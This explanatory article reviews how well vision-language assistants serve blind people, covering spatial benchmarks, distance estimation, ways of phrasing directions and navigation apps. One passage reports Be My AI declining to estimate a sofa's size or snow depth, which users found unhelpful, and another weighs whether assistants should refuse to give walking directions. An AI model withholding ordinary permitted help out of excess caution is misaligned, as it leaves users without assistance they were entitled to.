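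Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, still have trouble showing where in a photo an answer comes from. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) tested such models on VizWiz photos, checking both the answer and whether the model could mark the part of the photo that supported it. The models could give correct answers and still mark the wrong region. They may have guessed well, or they may be worse at marking regions than at reading. Either way, an app could not safely use those regions to tell someone where on a package the answer was.

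*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a study in which researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh tested 13 freely available models. The tests were based on a questionnaire developed with blind and visually impaired people. The models did best on simple questions about clear images and worse when a task called for precision or context. They were also less consistent in languages other than English, and some replied in English to questions in another language. The researchers presented this work in 2025, so the models are old by now. Still, the language problem suggests that the diary study's results may not apply as well elsewhere, since 18 of its 20 participants were in the United States.

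Most of the 13 models also struggled to read Braille from a photo, although Hildebrandt reports that targeted training could improve this. The models have to pick out tiny raised dots by light and shadow, so the result is weak evidence of how well they read printed labels.

Together, these tests suggest that 22.2 percent is too high for an assistant running on one of the best current models. How much too high is unclear, because none of the tests tried the diary questions on a newer model. The order of difficulty is more likely to have stayed the same, because small print still covers only a small part of a photo and a wrong digit is still as plausible as the right one. It therefore makes sense for a user in December 2026 to expect fewer errors than in 2024, but still to be more careful with a dose than with the color of a shirt.

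### What a good visual assistant would do

Better models would not resolve every complaint in the diary study. One participant, an athlete, wrote that using the app "just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!" She also disliked phrases such as "warm setting", because she didn't want an app to tell her how to feel. From the diaries, the interviews and earlier research, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues drew up nine behaviors that they call the "visual assistant" skill.

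| Behavior | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual communication | Describe a slice of pizza without calling it delicious-looking |
| Adaptive communication | Ask early on whether the user prefers short or long descriptions |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Find out what the user is trying to do and report what matters for it |
| Content quality guidance | Explain how to fix the photo, for example by slowly turning a can |
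| Comprehensive information | Give a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving out uncertain details |
| Contextual self-awareness | Adapt to the user's abilities and situation, for example by listening hands-free while the user eats |
| Privacy protection | Warn that an address is in view and explain how to keep it out of the photo |
| Transparent uncertainty | State how sure it is and suggest a check, such as smelling a fruit to see if it is ripe |
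| Graceful handoff | Refer the user to a specialist or a manual when it lacks the knowledge to help |

Developers could encourage these behaviors by training models on successful conversations between blind people and human assistants, putting instructions in the app, or giving users settings to adjust. Adding instructions would take the least work. VisionPal had almost none, so some of its faults may have been easy to fix. The researchers did not test whether an assistant that followed the list would make fewer errors.

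Some of the behaviors also conflict. A best guess with a caveat is fine for a cake, where the user can still ask someone about nuts before eating it. With a smudged dose, the same kind of answer would be "This is probably 200 mg", and a person in a hurry may remember only the number. The assistant should instead leave the number out, explain that the print is illegible, and ask for another photo or suggest calling the pharmacy.

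## Judging distance and position from an image

To estimate how far away a door is, an assistant has to use other knowledge, such as how tall doors usually are, because even a sharp photo does not contain the distance. Reading a medicine label is different because a sharp photo does contain the dose, even if the assistant misreads it. Blind people ask about distances and positions, but the two-week diary study of GPT-4o had too few such questions to show how reliable the answers are.

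In larger tests, current models are good at telling which of two things is nearer but poor at estimating how many meters away something is.

### Why one photo does not fix distance

An object takes up less of the picture the farther away it is. The pinhole model, the simplest mathematical description of a camera, turns this into a formula for an object that faces the camera:

distance = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ height in pixels

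The focal length describes how much the lens magnifies the scene. Suppose a door 2.0 meters tall spans 600 pixels and the camera has a focal length of 1,500 pixels. The door is then 1,500 × 2.0 ÷ 600 = 5.0 meters away.

Only the door's height of 600 pixels comes from the picture. If the door is really 2.4 meters tall, it is 6.0 meters away, but a calculation that assumes a standard door still gives 5.0 meters. If the phone used a wide-angle lens with a focal length of 750 pixels, a standard door that appears 600 pixels tall is only 2.5 meters away. The calculated distance is off by the same percentage as the assumed height or focal length.

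Bad framing can also make the pixel height wrong. If the top quarter of the door is outside the picture, only 450 pixels of its height are visible, and treating them as the whole door gives a distance of 6.7 meters.

*On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally describes why an object's height in an image isn't enough to determine its distance. Doubling both the object's size and its distance leaves its height in the image unchanged, and so does doubling both the camera's focal length and the distance. Knowing a chair's usual height helps with the first ambiguity, but the distance still can't be determined if the focal length is unknown.

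Resizing a photo causes the same problem, and some assistants shrink photos before the model receives them. If an app shrinks the picture of the door to half its width and height, the door spans 300 pixels and the focal length becomes 750 pixels, so the calculated distance is still 5.0 meters. A model that has learned to estimate distance for a focal length of 1,500 pixels will put the door 10 meters away.

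Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which they had trained to locate objects in three dimensions. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on indoor photos at their original size, 24.3 when the researchers shrank the photos to 80 percent of that size, and 31.6 when they enlarged them to 120 percent. The predicted positions shifted systematically, as expected from the formula.

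More varied training photos alone did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained the same model on six collections from different cameras, its score on the original photos fell to 35.4. A second model, with a built-in component for geometry, stayed at about 46. Both are small research models, so the size of the drop may differ in commercial assistants. The same ambiguity still affects any model that receives only the picture.

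### Learned guesses and real measurements

A vision-language model can estimate distance without working through the pinhole formula. It can learn from many examples that the sink is usually two or three meters away when a kitchen is photographed from the doorway. Such a guess may be good in an ordinary kitchen but bad in an unusual one.

*From Hallucination to Grounding* (Li and Yu, 2026) tested how well models can estimate measurements by guessing plausible values. Models listed the sizes, distances and directions of numbered objects in a photo, then repeated the task without the photo. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, scored 64.9 out of 100 with the photo and 45.3 without it. It kept more than two-thirds of its score despite having no information about what the objects were. An estimate such as "about two meters" can therefore be roughly right without much support from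 the picture.

Measuring distance takes more evidence than one ordinary photo contains. Stereo vision uses two cameras a known distance apart. A nearby object shifts a lot between the two pictures and a distant one shifts very little:

distance = focal length in pixels × distance between the cameras ÷ shift in pixels

With cameras 6 centimeters apart and a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an object that shifts 18 pixels between the two images is 5.0 meters away, however tall it is. If the software mismeasures the shift as 17 pixels, it calculates 5.3 meters. At 1 meter the shift is 90 pixels, so a one-pixel mistake changes the answer by only about a centimeter. Stereo is therefore most accurate close to the cameras.

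A single moving camera can provide similar evidence, because nearby things shift more than distant ones as it moves. The software can work out the shape of a room this way, but to work out its size it also needs a measurement of how far the camera moved, for example from the phone's motion sensors. Turning the phone on the spot hardly helps, because near and far objects then move across the picture together, so stepping sideways would work better.

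A depth sensor measures distance directly. LiDAR, the best-known kind, sends out laser light and calculates distance from the time the light takes to return. Apple began putting LiDAR scanners in its Pro iPhones in 2020, but an assistant can use the readings only if the app passes them to the model.

Good reconstruction software still has trouble with scale. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (Ropedia Research Team, 2026) tested programs that reconstruct a scene from several pictures. With five pictures per scene, the best program had an average depth error of 6 percent, but only after the researchers rescaled each program's output to match the typical depth in a laser scan of the scene. The program got the shape nearly right, but a user would also need the correct scale.

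### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

A user who asks where a mug is may want to know any of several things. Judging whether the mug or the kettle is nearer only requires ordering them by distance, but estimating how many meters away the mug is requires scale, which a single photo lacks. To judge whether the mug is left or right of the kettle from the camera's position, a model can mostly rely on where they appear in the picture. But to describe where the mug would be for someone sitting at the far end of the table, it has to work out how the scene looks from there.

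Li and Yu tested all four abilities in CRISP, a benchmark they published in June 2026. It has 9,839 questions about 1,162 single photos, half taken indoors and half from vehicles on the street. They generated the questions from three-dimensional measurements of each scene and labeled each object with a number, so the models didn't have to recognize any objects. They tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B.

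| Ability | Typical question | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing distances | Which is closer to the camera, object 1 or object 5? | 74.9% correct | 87.8% correct |
| Estimating meters | How far is object 1 from object 5? | 51.8 points out of 100 | 47.7 points out of 100 |
| Direction from the camera | Is object 1 in front of object 4? | 71.1% correct | 72.7% correct |
| Position from another viewpoint | If you stand at object 1 and face object 4, where is object 5? | 24.6% correct | 35.7% correct |

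The scores for answers in meters include partial credit, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages. The comparisons were also fairly easy, because Li and Yu used only distances that differed by more than a meter, and random guessing would get half of the two-way choices right. The 87.8 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which of two mugs on a table is closer.

The questions about distances in meters asked how far apart two objects were, but a blind user usually wants to know how far something is from the phone. CRISP tests that in a separate task, where the model lists everything in the scene. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 64.3 out of 100. The score is 100 minus the percentage error, with a minimum of zero, so GPT-5.2's answers were off by about 36 percent on average, or more if some errors exceeded 100 percent. For something 3 meters away, that is an average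 error of at least about 1.1 meters.

The models did much worse on questions that required imagining another viewpoint. The best, Cambrian-S, which was trained for spatial tasks, answered only 38.5 percent correctly. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered some scores, especially on questions that take several steps.

### How benchmarks score an answer in meters

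CRISP takes its partial-credit scoring from VSI-Bench, a widely used benchmark with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. The score is called mean relative accuracy. It starts from the relative error:

relative error = difference between the answer and the true value ÷ true value

An answer's score is the fraction of ten limits (5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 percent) that its relative error is below. If a chair is 3 meters away and the model answers 4 meters, the relative error is 1 ÷ 3, or about 33 percent. That is below four of the ten limits (35, 40, 45 and 50 percent), so the answer scores 0.4. Benchmarks usually multiply the average score by 100, so an average of 0.4 becomes 40 points.

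An answer of 3.2 meters would score 0.9, and 1.5 meters would score 0. Answers of 2 meters and 4 meters would both score 0.4, but a user who expects the chair at 4 meters may walk into it, while one who expects it at 2 meters will probably stop short and feel around for it.

The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model can score 40 by always estimating a third too high, or by being exactly right four times in ten and wildly wrong the other six. A developer could correct for the first model's constant error, so that model could still be useful. The second would be hard to use because the user couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

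*Ropedia Xperience 2* uses an all-or-nothing rule instead. An answer is correct only if it falls within 10 percent of the true distance or within 0.1 meters, whichever is larger. For the chair at 3 meters, any answer from 2.7 to 3.3 meters is correct, and an answer of 4 meters gets no credit.

### What the newest models can do

The November 2026 test in *Ropedia Xperience 2* includes GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model than those in CRISP. The researchers asked 500 questions about 20 places, 15 indoors and 5 outdoors, which they had measured with a handheld laser scanner.

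| Model | Depth | Relative position | Distance in meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 77.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 90.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 91.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6% | 92.8% | 27.4% |

GPT-4o answered 30 percent of the depth questions wrong, and GPT-6 Astra only 8 percent. Distance estimates improved much less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, still had the best result. GPT-6 Astra got 23 of the benchmark's 84 distance questions right and Gemini got 28, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's share of correct answers is about 19 to 38 percent, so even at the upper end, most of its distance estimates would fall outside the tolerance.

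Models also make mistakes on harder comparisons. In VSI-Bench, models answer eight kinds of questions about a video of a room. For relative distance, the model must identify which of several objects is closest to another one. For relative direction, it must work out where something would be for a person standing at one object and facing another. *Spatial-TTT* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for people and several models, and *SpatialMind* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds results for two commercial models from mid-2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

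| Who answered | All eight tasks | Distance in meters | Relative distance | Relative direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.2 | 47.0 | 94.7 | 95.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Random choice | 34.0 | 32.0 | 25.1 | 47.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 55.0 | 34.4 | 63.7 | 48.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.0 | 42.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.2 | 26.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
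| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.5 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 50.3 | Zhao and colleagues |

People also find it hard to estimate distances in meters. They scored 47.0 on this task, compared with 94.7 on relative distance. It is one of the two tasks people do worst, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored close to them on it. If every answer were off by the same proportion, the human score would mean an error of about 29 percent, or 0.9 meters at a distance of 3 meters. At that distance, the error would be about 1.0 meter for Gemini and 1.2 meters for GPT-5.6 Luna. A sighted volunteer on a video call may therefore be little better than these models at estimating meters, but can keep watching and correct the estimate as the user moves.

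The models were furthest behind people on relative direction. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better than random guessing and Gemini 3.5 Flash only slightly better, while people were almost always right. The human figures come from a subset of 400 questions, but that can't explain a gap as large as 45 points.

Results on MindCube-Tiny, a set of 1,050 questions that also tests reasoning about changing viewpoints, support the same conclusion. The questions show several pictures of a scene from different positions and ask about things that are hidden or would look different from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues report that people scored 94.5 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 63.9 percent and GPT-5 56.3 percent. Random guessing would score 33 percent.

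A blind user can therefore trust a direction such as "left of the kettle" more while the phone is still where it took the photo. Once the user has walked around the table, taking a new photo is safer than asking the assistant to work out the new position from the old one.

### Is 10 percent the right tolerance?

None of these benchmarks tested how accurate a distance estimate must be for a blind person who is about to walk or reach. The accuracy needed probably depends on the task and on what the person can feel along the way.

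The 10 percent rule in *Ropedia Xperience 2* allows an error of half a meter for a door 5 meters away. That is stricter than necessary for someone crossing a familiar room with a cane. If the assistant answered 6.5 meters, the person would still walk toward the door and find it by touch. Many answers that count as wrong under the rule would be good enough for this task.

Reaching for a mug 60 centimeters away is more demanding. The rule allows an error of 10 centimeters, about the width of a hand, which is enough to knock the mug over. That may be acceptable if the mug is empty and the person reaches slowly, but not if it is full of hot tea. With an error of a third, which is closer to the test results, the assistant could estimate the distance as anywhere from 40 to 80 centimeters.

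A 10 percent margin of error in distance is too large at the top of a staircase. At 3 meters, it allows an error of 30 centimeters, roughly the depth of a step. A person who believes the first step is that much farther away than it is could fall, so a photo-based estimate can't replace a cane there.

An accurate distance is also of little use if the direction is wrong. Someone who walks 10 degrees off course will be almost 90 centimeters to one side after 5 meters and may miss a door. At arm's length, the same error moves the hand about 11 centimeters to the side. Scoring only the distance estimate misses this error, as does asking only whether an object is to the left or right. A useful test for blind people would measure how far the hand or foot ends up from the target, and count a collision as worse than stopping short.

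### What geometric training adds

Developers can improve the learned guess by training models on geometry. Zhao and colleagues combined a vision-language model with VGGT, a program that reconstructs three-dimensional structure from ordinary pictures. Their system, SpatialMind, takes information from three levels of VGGT. The first level mostly captures edges and sudden changes in depth, while the last captures the layout of the whole room. The system weights the levels differently for each question, so it can use more fine detail for a question about distance than for one about a route.

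The larger version of SpatialMind scored 66.1 on estimating distances in meters in VSI-Bench, well above the 47.0 that people scored. If every estimate were off by the same percentage, its score would correspond to an error of about 19 percent, or 0.6 meters over a distance of 3 meters.

Much of the improvement came from the training questions. Qwen3.5-4B, the language model in the smaller version of SpatialMind, scored 35.6 on distance on its own. Training it on the same spatial questions as SpatialMind, without VGGT, raised the score by 17 points to 52.6. The full system, which adds VGGT's geometry, scored about 12 points higher, at 65.0.

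The training data also included rooms from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans that supplied some of the videos for VSI-Bench. Even if none of the test rooms were included, the system was trained on similar rooms and questions, so its lead over people may shrink in a cluttered garage or on a train platform.

Training can also target the camera problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the camera's focal length, trained it on pictures with artificially altered camera settings, and added depth information from another program. On enlarged photos, its score for placing objects rose from 39.1 to 52.1. Altering the training pictures alone raised the score to 42.0, and supplying the focal length alone raised it to 41.2. A phone already has the focal length of its lens, so an app could supply it without asking the user.

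### What a depth sensor adds

In *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments*, Salmasi, Yu and Westerlund (2026) compared their own LiDAR system with BehAV, an earlier robot system that estimated distance from the image alone. They placed a traffic cone, a car, a bicycle and a dumpster at four distances from a wheeled robot and measured the true distances with a tape measure.

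| True distance | Average error, image alone | Average error, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.74 m | 0.17 m |
| 5 m | 1.48 m | 0.22 m |
| 10 m | 1.98 m | 0.18 m (without the cone) |
| 20 m | 4.00 m | 0.25 m (without the cone) |
| All measurements | 2.05 m | 0.20 m |

At 2 meters, the distance most relevant to someone indoors, the image-based estimates for the car and the bicycle were each off by a meter. LiDAR was off by less than half a meter in every valid measurement, even at 20 meters. The image-based system used GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better, but LiDAR was roughly ten times as accurate.

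The LiDAR system first finds the requested object in the camera image and traces its outline. It keeps only the laser points inside the outline, throws out those with unusual distances, and takes the median of the rest. The sensor measures the distance, but the vision models identify the object, so if they pick the wrong bottle, the user will get a precise distance to that bottle instead.

The system also needs at least seven usable laser points. The cone returned too few at 10 and 20 meters, so the table omits it at those distances. A phone's scanner is smaller and has a shorter range than the robot's, so a cup on the far side of a room could also return too few points. Glass is another weakness because much of the laser light passes through it. *Ropedia Xperience 2* describes covering windows and other transparent surfaces where possible before scanning, but a blind user can't cover a shop's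 glass door.

A language model can make good use of accurate measurements. When Li and Yu gave GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the true sizes, distances and directions along with each photo, its score for distance in meters rose to 100. But it got only 48.8 percent of the direction questions right, fewer than with the photo alone. They suspect that the model interpreted words such as "front" from a different viewpoint than the data did. An app that adds a depth sensor therefore also has to make clear what each position is relative to.

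When the robot has too few laser points, it keeps heading toward the object without assuming a distance. Once it has enough, it stops, takes a new picture and scan, and measures again. A visual assistant could similarly give a blind person the direction of a chair first and add the distance only when the phone is close enough to measure it.

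## Turning a spatial answer into directions a blind person can use

An assistant can correctly say that a mug is "in the top left of the image" and still not help a blind person pick it up, because the person needs to know which way to move a hand and how far. In the lab part of their study, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues had blind participants look for an exit door with Be My AI. One woman rated the app "helpful" even though its answers alone had not got her to the door. The researchers suspect that some participants wanted to be positive about the technology, so a good rating is weak evidence that the directions worked.

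### Four ways to describe where a mug is

The same mug can have several correct positions, depending on the reference point.

| Wording | What the assistant has to know | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Top left of the image" | Where the mug appears in the photo | Where the phone was pointing and how wide its view is |
| "At your ten o'clock" | Which way the user's body faces | That twelve o'clock is straight ahead |
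| "Left of your hand" | Where the hand and the mug both are | Nothing more |
| "Beside the laptop" | Which object is the laptop and how the mug lies relative to it | Where the laptop is |

The first wording is the easiest for a model because everything it needs is in the photo, but it leaves the user to work out where the mug is in the room. Even "top" is ambiguous. If the phone faces a shelf, things near the top of the picture are higher up. If the phone is tilted down at a table, they are usually farther away, so someone who reaches up will miss.

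Clock directions put the user at the center of a clock face, with three o'clock to the right and 30 degrees between hours. The assistant has only the phone's view, so it also needs to know how the phone was turned relative to the user's body. A typical phone's main camera takes in about 70 degrees at most, or 35 degrees to each side. If the phone is pointing straight ahead, a mug at ten o'clock, which is 60 degrees to the left, isn't in the photo.

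The user's hand works well as a reference point at close range because people can feel where their own hand is. But it has to be in the picture, which is awkward for someone holding a phone in one hand and a cane in the other. A landmark such as the laptop still works when the user turns or walks around the table, because the mug stays beside it. The landmark should be something the user can find by touch or sound. If there are three folders, "beside the red folder" is little help because the user can't feel which one is red. *InSight* (2026), which describes a phone app for walking in unfamiliar places, notes that blind pedestrians use the cane and tactile or auditory landmarks instead of visual ones.

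In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, some participants wanted positions relative to themselves or to a pointing hand, such as "to the left of your hand", while others preferred a familiar object. One man suggested using a laptop as "a fixed point of reference". By default, Be My AI gave positions relative to the image frame, which participants found harder to act on. With only 11 participants, the study can't establish which alternative is best, and the best choice probably differs between crossing a room and reaching across a desk.

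One participant got a better answer by telling the app that she was blind, couldn't see what was in the frame and needed to know what was around the object. The app then described the nearby items and where they were relative to the one she wanted. Users of an app made for blind people should not have to explain this, and a standing instruction to the model might make that unnecessary.

An answer with a good reference point can still leave out something important. One woman disliked reaching out into space because people knock things over that way. In the lab, she asked whether any cups of liquid were near the soup she was looking for. Another participant, looking for her TV remote, wanted the app to tell her that the remote wasn't in the picture so she could move on to the next photo.

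### What an error of one clock hour costs

Suppose a user goes exactly the right distance but in the wrong direction. The gap between where they end up and the target is:

miss = 2 × distance × sin(half the angle of the error)

An error of one hour in a clock-face direction is 30 degrees. At arm's length, about 0.6 meters, the hand misses by 2 × 0.6 × sin(15°), or 0.3 meters. At 3 meters, the person misses by 1.6 meters, enough to walk past a doorway.

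Even a correct clock direction is only approximate, because each hour covers everything within 15 degrees on either side. That rounding alone can make a person miss by 0.16 meters at arm's length and 0.8 meters at 3 meters.

Distance errors make this worse. Current models' estimates of distance from a photo are often off by about a third. If the mug is 3 meters away and the user walks 4 meters in a direction that is off by one clock hour, they end up about 2.1 meters from the mug.

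Users can limit drift by stopping early to take a new photo. After 1 meter, they have drifted only about half a meter. A clock direction is good enough to start someone across a room, but for the last arm's length, a position relative to the hand is much safer.

### Steps, meters or neither

Be My AI tended to avoid giving distances. It also would not estimate the size of a sofa for a woman choosing a cover, or the depth of snow for a man who had asked it to guess. This caution is understandable because such estimates are poor, but participants still wanted to know how far to go. One suggested a direction like "take five steps".

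Steps are easier to act on than meters because people can count them, but the assistant then needs the length of the user's step as well as the distance. If it estimates 3 meters and assumes 60-centimeter steps, it will answer "five steps". Someone who takes 45-centimeter steps will stop at 2.25 meters, and someone who takes 75-centimeter steps at 3.75 meters. People probably also shorten their steps in unfamiliar places, where they most need directions. An app could measure step length with the phone's motion sensors, or ask the user to walk a known distance once.

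*Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar, 2026) reports a pilot study in which mobility instructors remotely guided ten blind people while watching through chest-mounted cameras. The instructors used "left", "right" or clock terms, referred to nearby walls to keep people aligned, and preferred phrases such as "keep walking straight" to numeric distances. They could rely on such phrases because they could see when to tell the person to stop.

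An assistant with only one photo can't do that, so it has to give the user another way to know when to stop. For example, if it says "About five steps, until your cane touches the counter," the user will know where to stop even if the step count is wrong.

### Tests of instructions for blind walkers

In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can adapt directions to the user. They turned videos of real places into editable three-dimensional scenes and added obstacles such as cones and low barriers. Models then wrote directions for the same routes for different users, including a humanoid robot and a blind person. The test covered 1,931 routes in 100 scenes.

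A model had to give the robot distances in meters and the correct side for a detour. It had to give the blind person steps and clock directions, state the risks and avoid wording that depends on sight. An instruction counted as a success only if it met every requirement for that user.

| Model | Guidance for the robot | Guidance for the blind person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.8% | 18.3% |
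| Molmo2 8B | 52.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48.3% | 26.5% |
| Idefics3 8B | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 38.9% | 43.6% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 27.5% | 27.6% |

The four models that were best at directing the robot did much worse for the blind person, while the other three did about as well or slightly better. The requirements for the two tasks differ, so part of each drop may come from the scoring. But how well a model described ordinary routes did not predict how well it directed a blind person. Molmo2's instructions for blind people were the most similar overall to the reference instructions, yet only 13.1 percent of them met every requirement.

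Some models also failed to recognize that a route could be fine for the robot but dangerous for a blind person. A low barrier, for example, might require only a simple detour by the robot but pose a high risk to a blind person. Idefics3 classified the route correctly for the robot but wrongly for the blind person in 38.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.2 percent for Qwen3-VL.

These models are small and open, and two commercial models didn't show the same large drop. On a subset of 200 routes, Gemini 3.6's instructions succeeded slightly more often for the blind person (51.5 percent) than for the robot (47.0 percent), while GPT-4o's succeeded slightly less often (42.5 against 46.5 percent). Nearly half of Gemini's instructions for blind people still failed.

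The prompts made the task easier than real guidance by giving the distance in steps and the clock directions of the goal and the obstacle, so the models did not have to work these out from the pictures. The researchers used measurements, without blind annotators, to decide what counted as risky, and they acknowledge that people with lived experience would help in borderline cases. They also scored the text of the instructions instead of having blind people follow them. Scores were lower in a check on 30 real-world routes, but that is too few for a firm estimate.

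Kuribayashi and colleagues had a simulated pedestrian carry out the instructions on 12 routes. The best model got the pedestrian to the goal in 50 percent of runs. Another model succeeded slightly more often than its nearest rival (47 against 44 percent), even though its wording matched the reference instructions much less closely. Comparing wording is therefore a poor substitute for testing where people end up. The researchers also describe confusing "left" with "right" as a common error, which may barely affect a wording comparison because only one word differs.

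### Training models on what a follower would do

A model trained only to imitate reference instructions has the same problem, because it can copy nearly every word and still get the direction wrong. Zhao, Wang and Li (2025), in *LaF-GRPO*, added a simulated follower to the training. A second language model, which receives no image, reads each instruction as a blind person might and converts it into a direction, a distance and whether it contains a detailed hazard warning. The training program compares these with the correct move:

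follower reward = 0.4 if the direction matches + 0.4 if the distance matches + 0.2 if the warning matches

Suppose the correct move is half a meter toward eleven o'clock, with a warning about a pole. "Ten o'clock, half a meter, pole ahead" earns a reward of 0.6. "Five o'clock, half a meter, pole ahead" earns the same, although it would send the walker in the opposite direction. A reward that fell gradually as the error grew would suit the purpose better.

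Training with the follower raised accuracy only slightly, from 67.3 to 68.1 percent, with half credit for getting only the direction or only the distance right. The effect on clarity was larger. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the instructions from follower training in 58.3 percent of comparisons. Clearer instructions can still be wrong, and in one published example of improved clarity, both versions told the walker to turn left toward eleven o'clock when the correct move was straight ahead.

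All of this took place in simulated towns, and no blind person tried the instructions. The training favored phrases such as "two small steps", which are easy for a language model to interpret but mean different distances to different people.

Other training methods more directly reward answers for looking like good directions. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that runs offline on a phone. The reward adds 0.08 points for each direction word, up to 0.24, and 0.20 for a distance in meters, but subtracts 0.20 for hedges such as "appears to be" or "I cannot". This could teach a model to give a confident distance when it should answer that it can't tell. The model also took 27 seconds per image on a mid-range phone, in which time someone walking at 1 meter per second would travel 27 meters.

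### Mobilio's continuous guidance

Mobilio, a research app from Harvard, replaces most verbal directions with beeps, according to *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, an August 2026 article from the university's engineering school. The app combines data from the phone's camera, GPS and motion sensors, plus LiDAR if the phone has it. A vision model trained on pictures from a pedestrian's viewpoint finds sidewalks, crosswalks and other surfaces. The app then plans a path and plays beeps from the left or right to steer the user along it.

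Guiding the user with beeps avoids several problems with spoken directions. The user doesn't have to convert a clock hour into an angle or count steps, and the next beep can correct a small drift. Nature Asia (2026) reports that users wear the phone on the chest, which keeps the camera roughly in line with the body. Mobilio measures how accurately each person follows the beeps and adjusts the cues and their pitch to suit them.

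Fourteen volunteers from a center for blind people in Massachusetts tested Mobilio on a planned outdoor route and an indoor obstacle course. Each used a white cane and completed the tasks both with Mobilio and with Google Maps. With Mobilio, they finished the outdoor route about 13 percent faster and touched about 41 percent fewer obstacles indoors than with Google Maps. Harvard SEAS also reports that Mobilio was about as reliable as a human guide at getting people to the destination without major errors.

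The results are encouraging because blind people walked the routes. Still, a test with 14 people on prepared courses can't show how often the app would fail on a busy street. Google Maps doesn't detect obstacles, so the indoor comparison mainly shows what Mobilio adds to a cane. It doesn't separate the effect of the beeps from the effect of the sensors and path planning, so it can't show that beeps are better than spoken directions based on the same information.

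Other sounds and vibrations can also guide the user. *Enhanced Accessibility for Mobile Indoor Navigation* (2026) describes an app with clicks that speed up as the user drifts off course. It can also give clock directions as vibrations, with two pulses for two o'clock, or give a success signal when the user has turned the right way. The success signal lets the user know when to stop turning, which a spoken "turn right" doesn't.

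### Should an assistant give walking directions?

Makers warn against using their assistants for navigation, and Be My AI's terms state that it is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid". People still ask it where things are. Many questions are about finding objects such as a remote or a jar, but a question about an exit door is a request for directions.

The argument for refusing to give directions is that a wrong one can injure someone before they notice the mistake. An assistant working from one photo can't react to a bicycle that arrives a second later. Even correct directions can distract the listener. One diary participant said she wouldn't use the app in the street because it would make her less aware of her surroundings. According to Kuribayashi and colleagues, mobility guides stay silent at intersections as a standard strategy, for much the same reason.

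Refusing to give directions can also leave blind people without help they need. *NavGraph* (Mascetti, Ahmetovic and colleagues, 2025) notes that blind people often avoid traveling alone or keep to familiar routes, and often need sighted help elsewhere. NYU Langone Health reports that in a study of 20 people, an earlier phone app, UNav, led to fewer wrong turns and cane contacts than travel directions given in person. UNav was built for navigation, so the result doesn't show that a general assistant would do as well, but it weakens the case for always refusing to give directions.

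An assistant could instead answer with a warning, but the warning has to be specific to the photo. Users will soon skip a reminder to "be careful" if it follows every answer. If the assistant says "The door is ahead, but a table hides the floor in front of it," the user knows where to check with a cane.

Others would leave the choice to users, who already set their own limits. One participant was willing to use Be My AI alone in the daytime but not at night, and another preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her path. Respecting such choices treats blind people as adults who manage risk every day. But they can't weigh the risk properly without knowing how often the directions are wrong, and terms of service don't include that figure.

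Part of the dispute comes from using "mobility aid" to mean two different things. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation technology, notes that designers of early electronic aids and satellite navigation meant them to complement the cane. GPS doesn't detect obstacles, but it can help someone with a cane work out which street to take. Likewise, an assistant can help a user find a door even if it can't be relied on to judge whether the way there is safe.

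The most defensible policy is probably to limit directions according to the harm a wrong answer could cause. For a jar on a shelf, the assistant should give its best direction relative to the user's hand. For a door across a room, it should give a direction, mention any obstacles it can identify, and rely on the user to check the floor with a cane. It should not tell anyone that a road is clear to cross.

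## Live video, glasses and moving scenes

With live video, a blind person no longer has to take a photo, wait for the answer and try again if the label was out of the picture. They can keep the camera running and talk to the assistant while turning a can in front of it. But the assistant also has to answer before the scene changes, which matters far more when the person is walking toward a flight of stairs than when they are identifying a can on a table.

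### How a live assistant works

Most live systems pick still frames from the video and give them to the model along with the question. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built mostly from blind people's own videos, gave OpenAI's models one frame per second. A cyclist riding at 5 meters per second covers 5 meters between frames. Other models take a fixed number of frames however long the video is, so eight frames spread over a 40-second clip would be one every five seconds.

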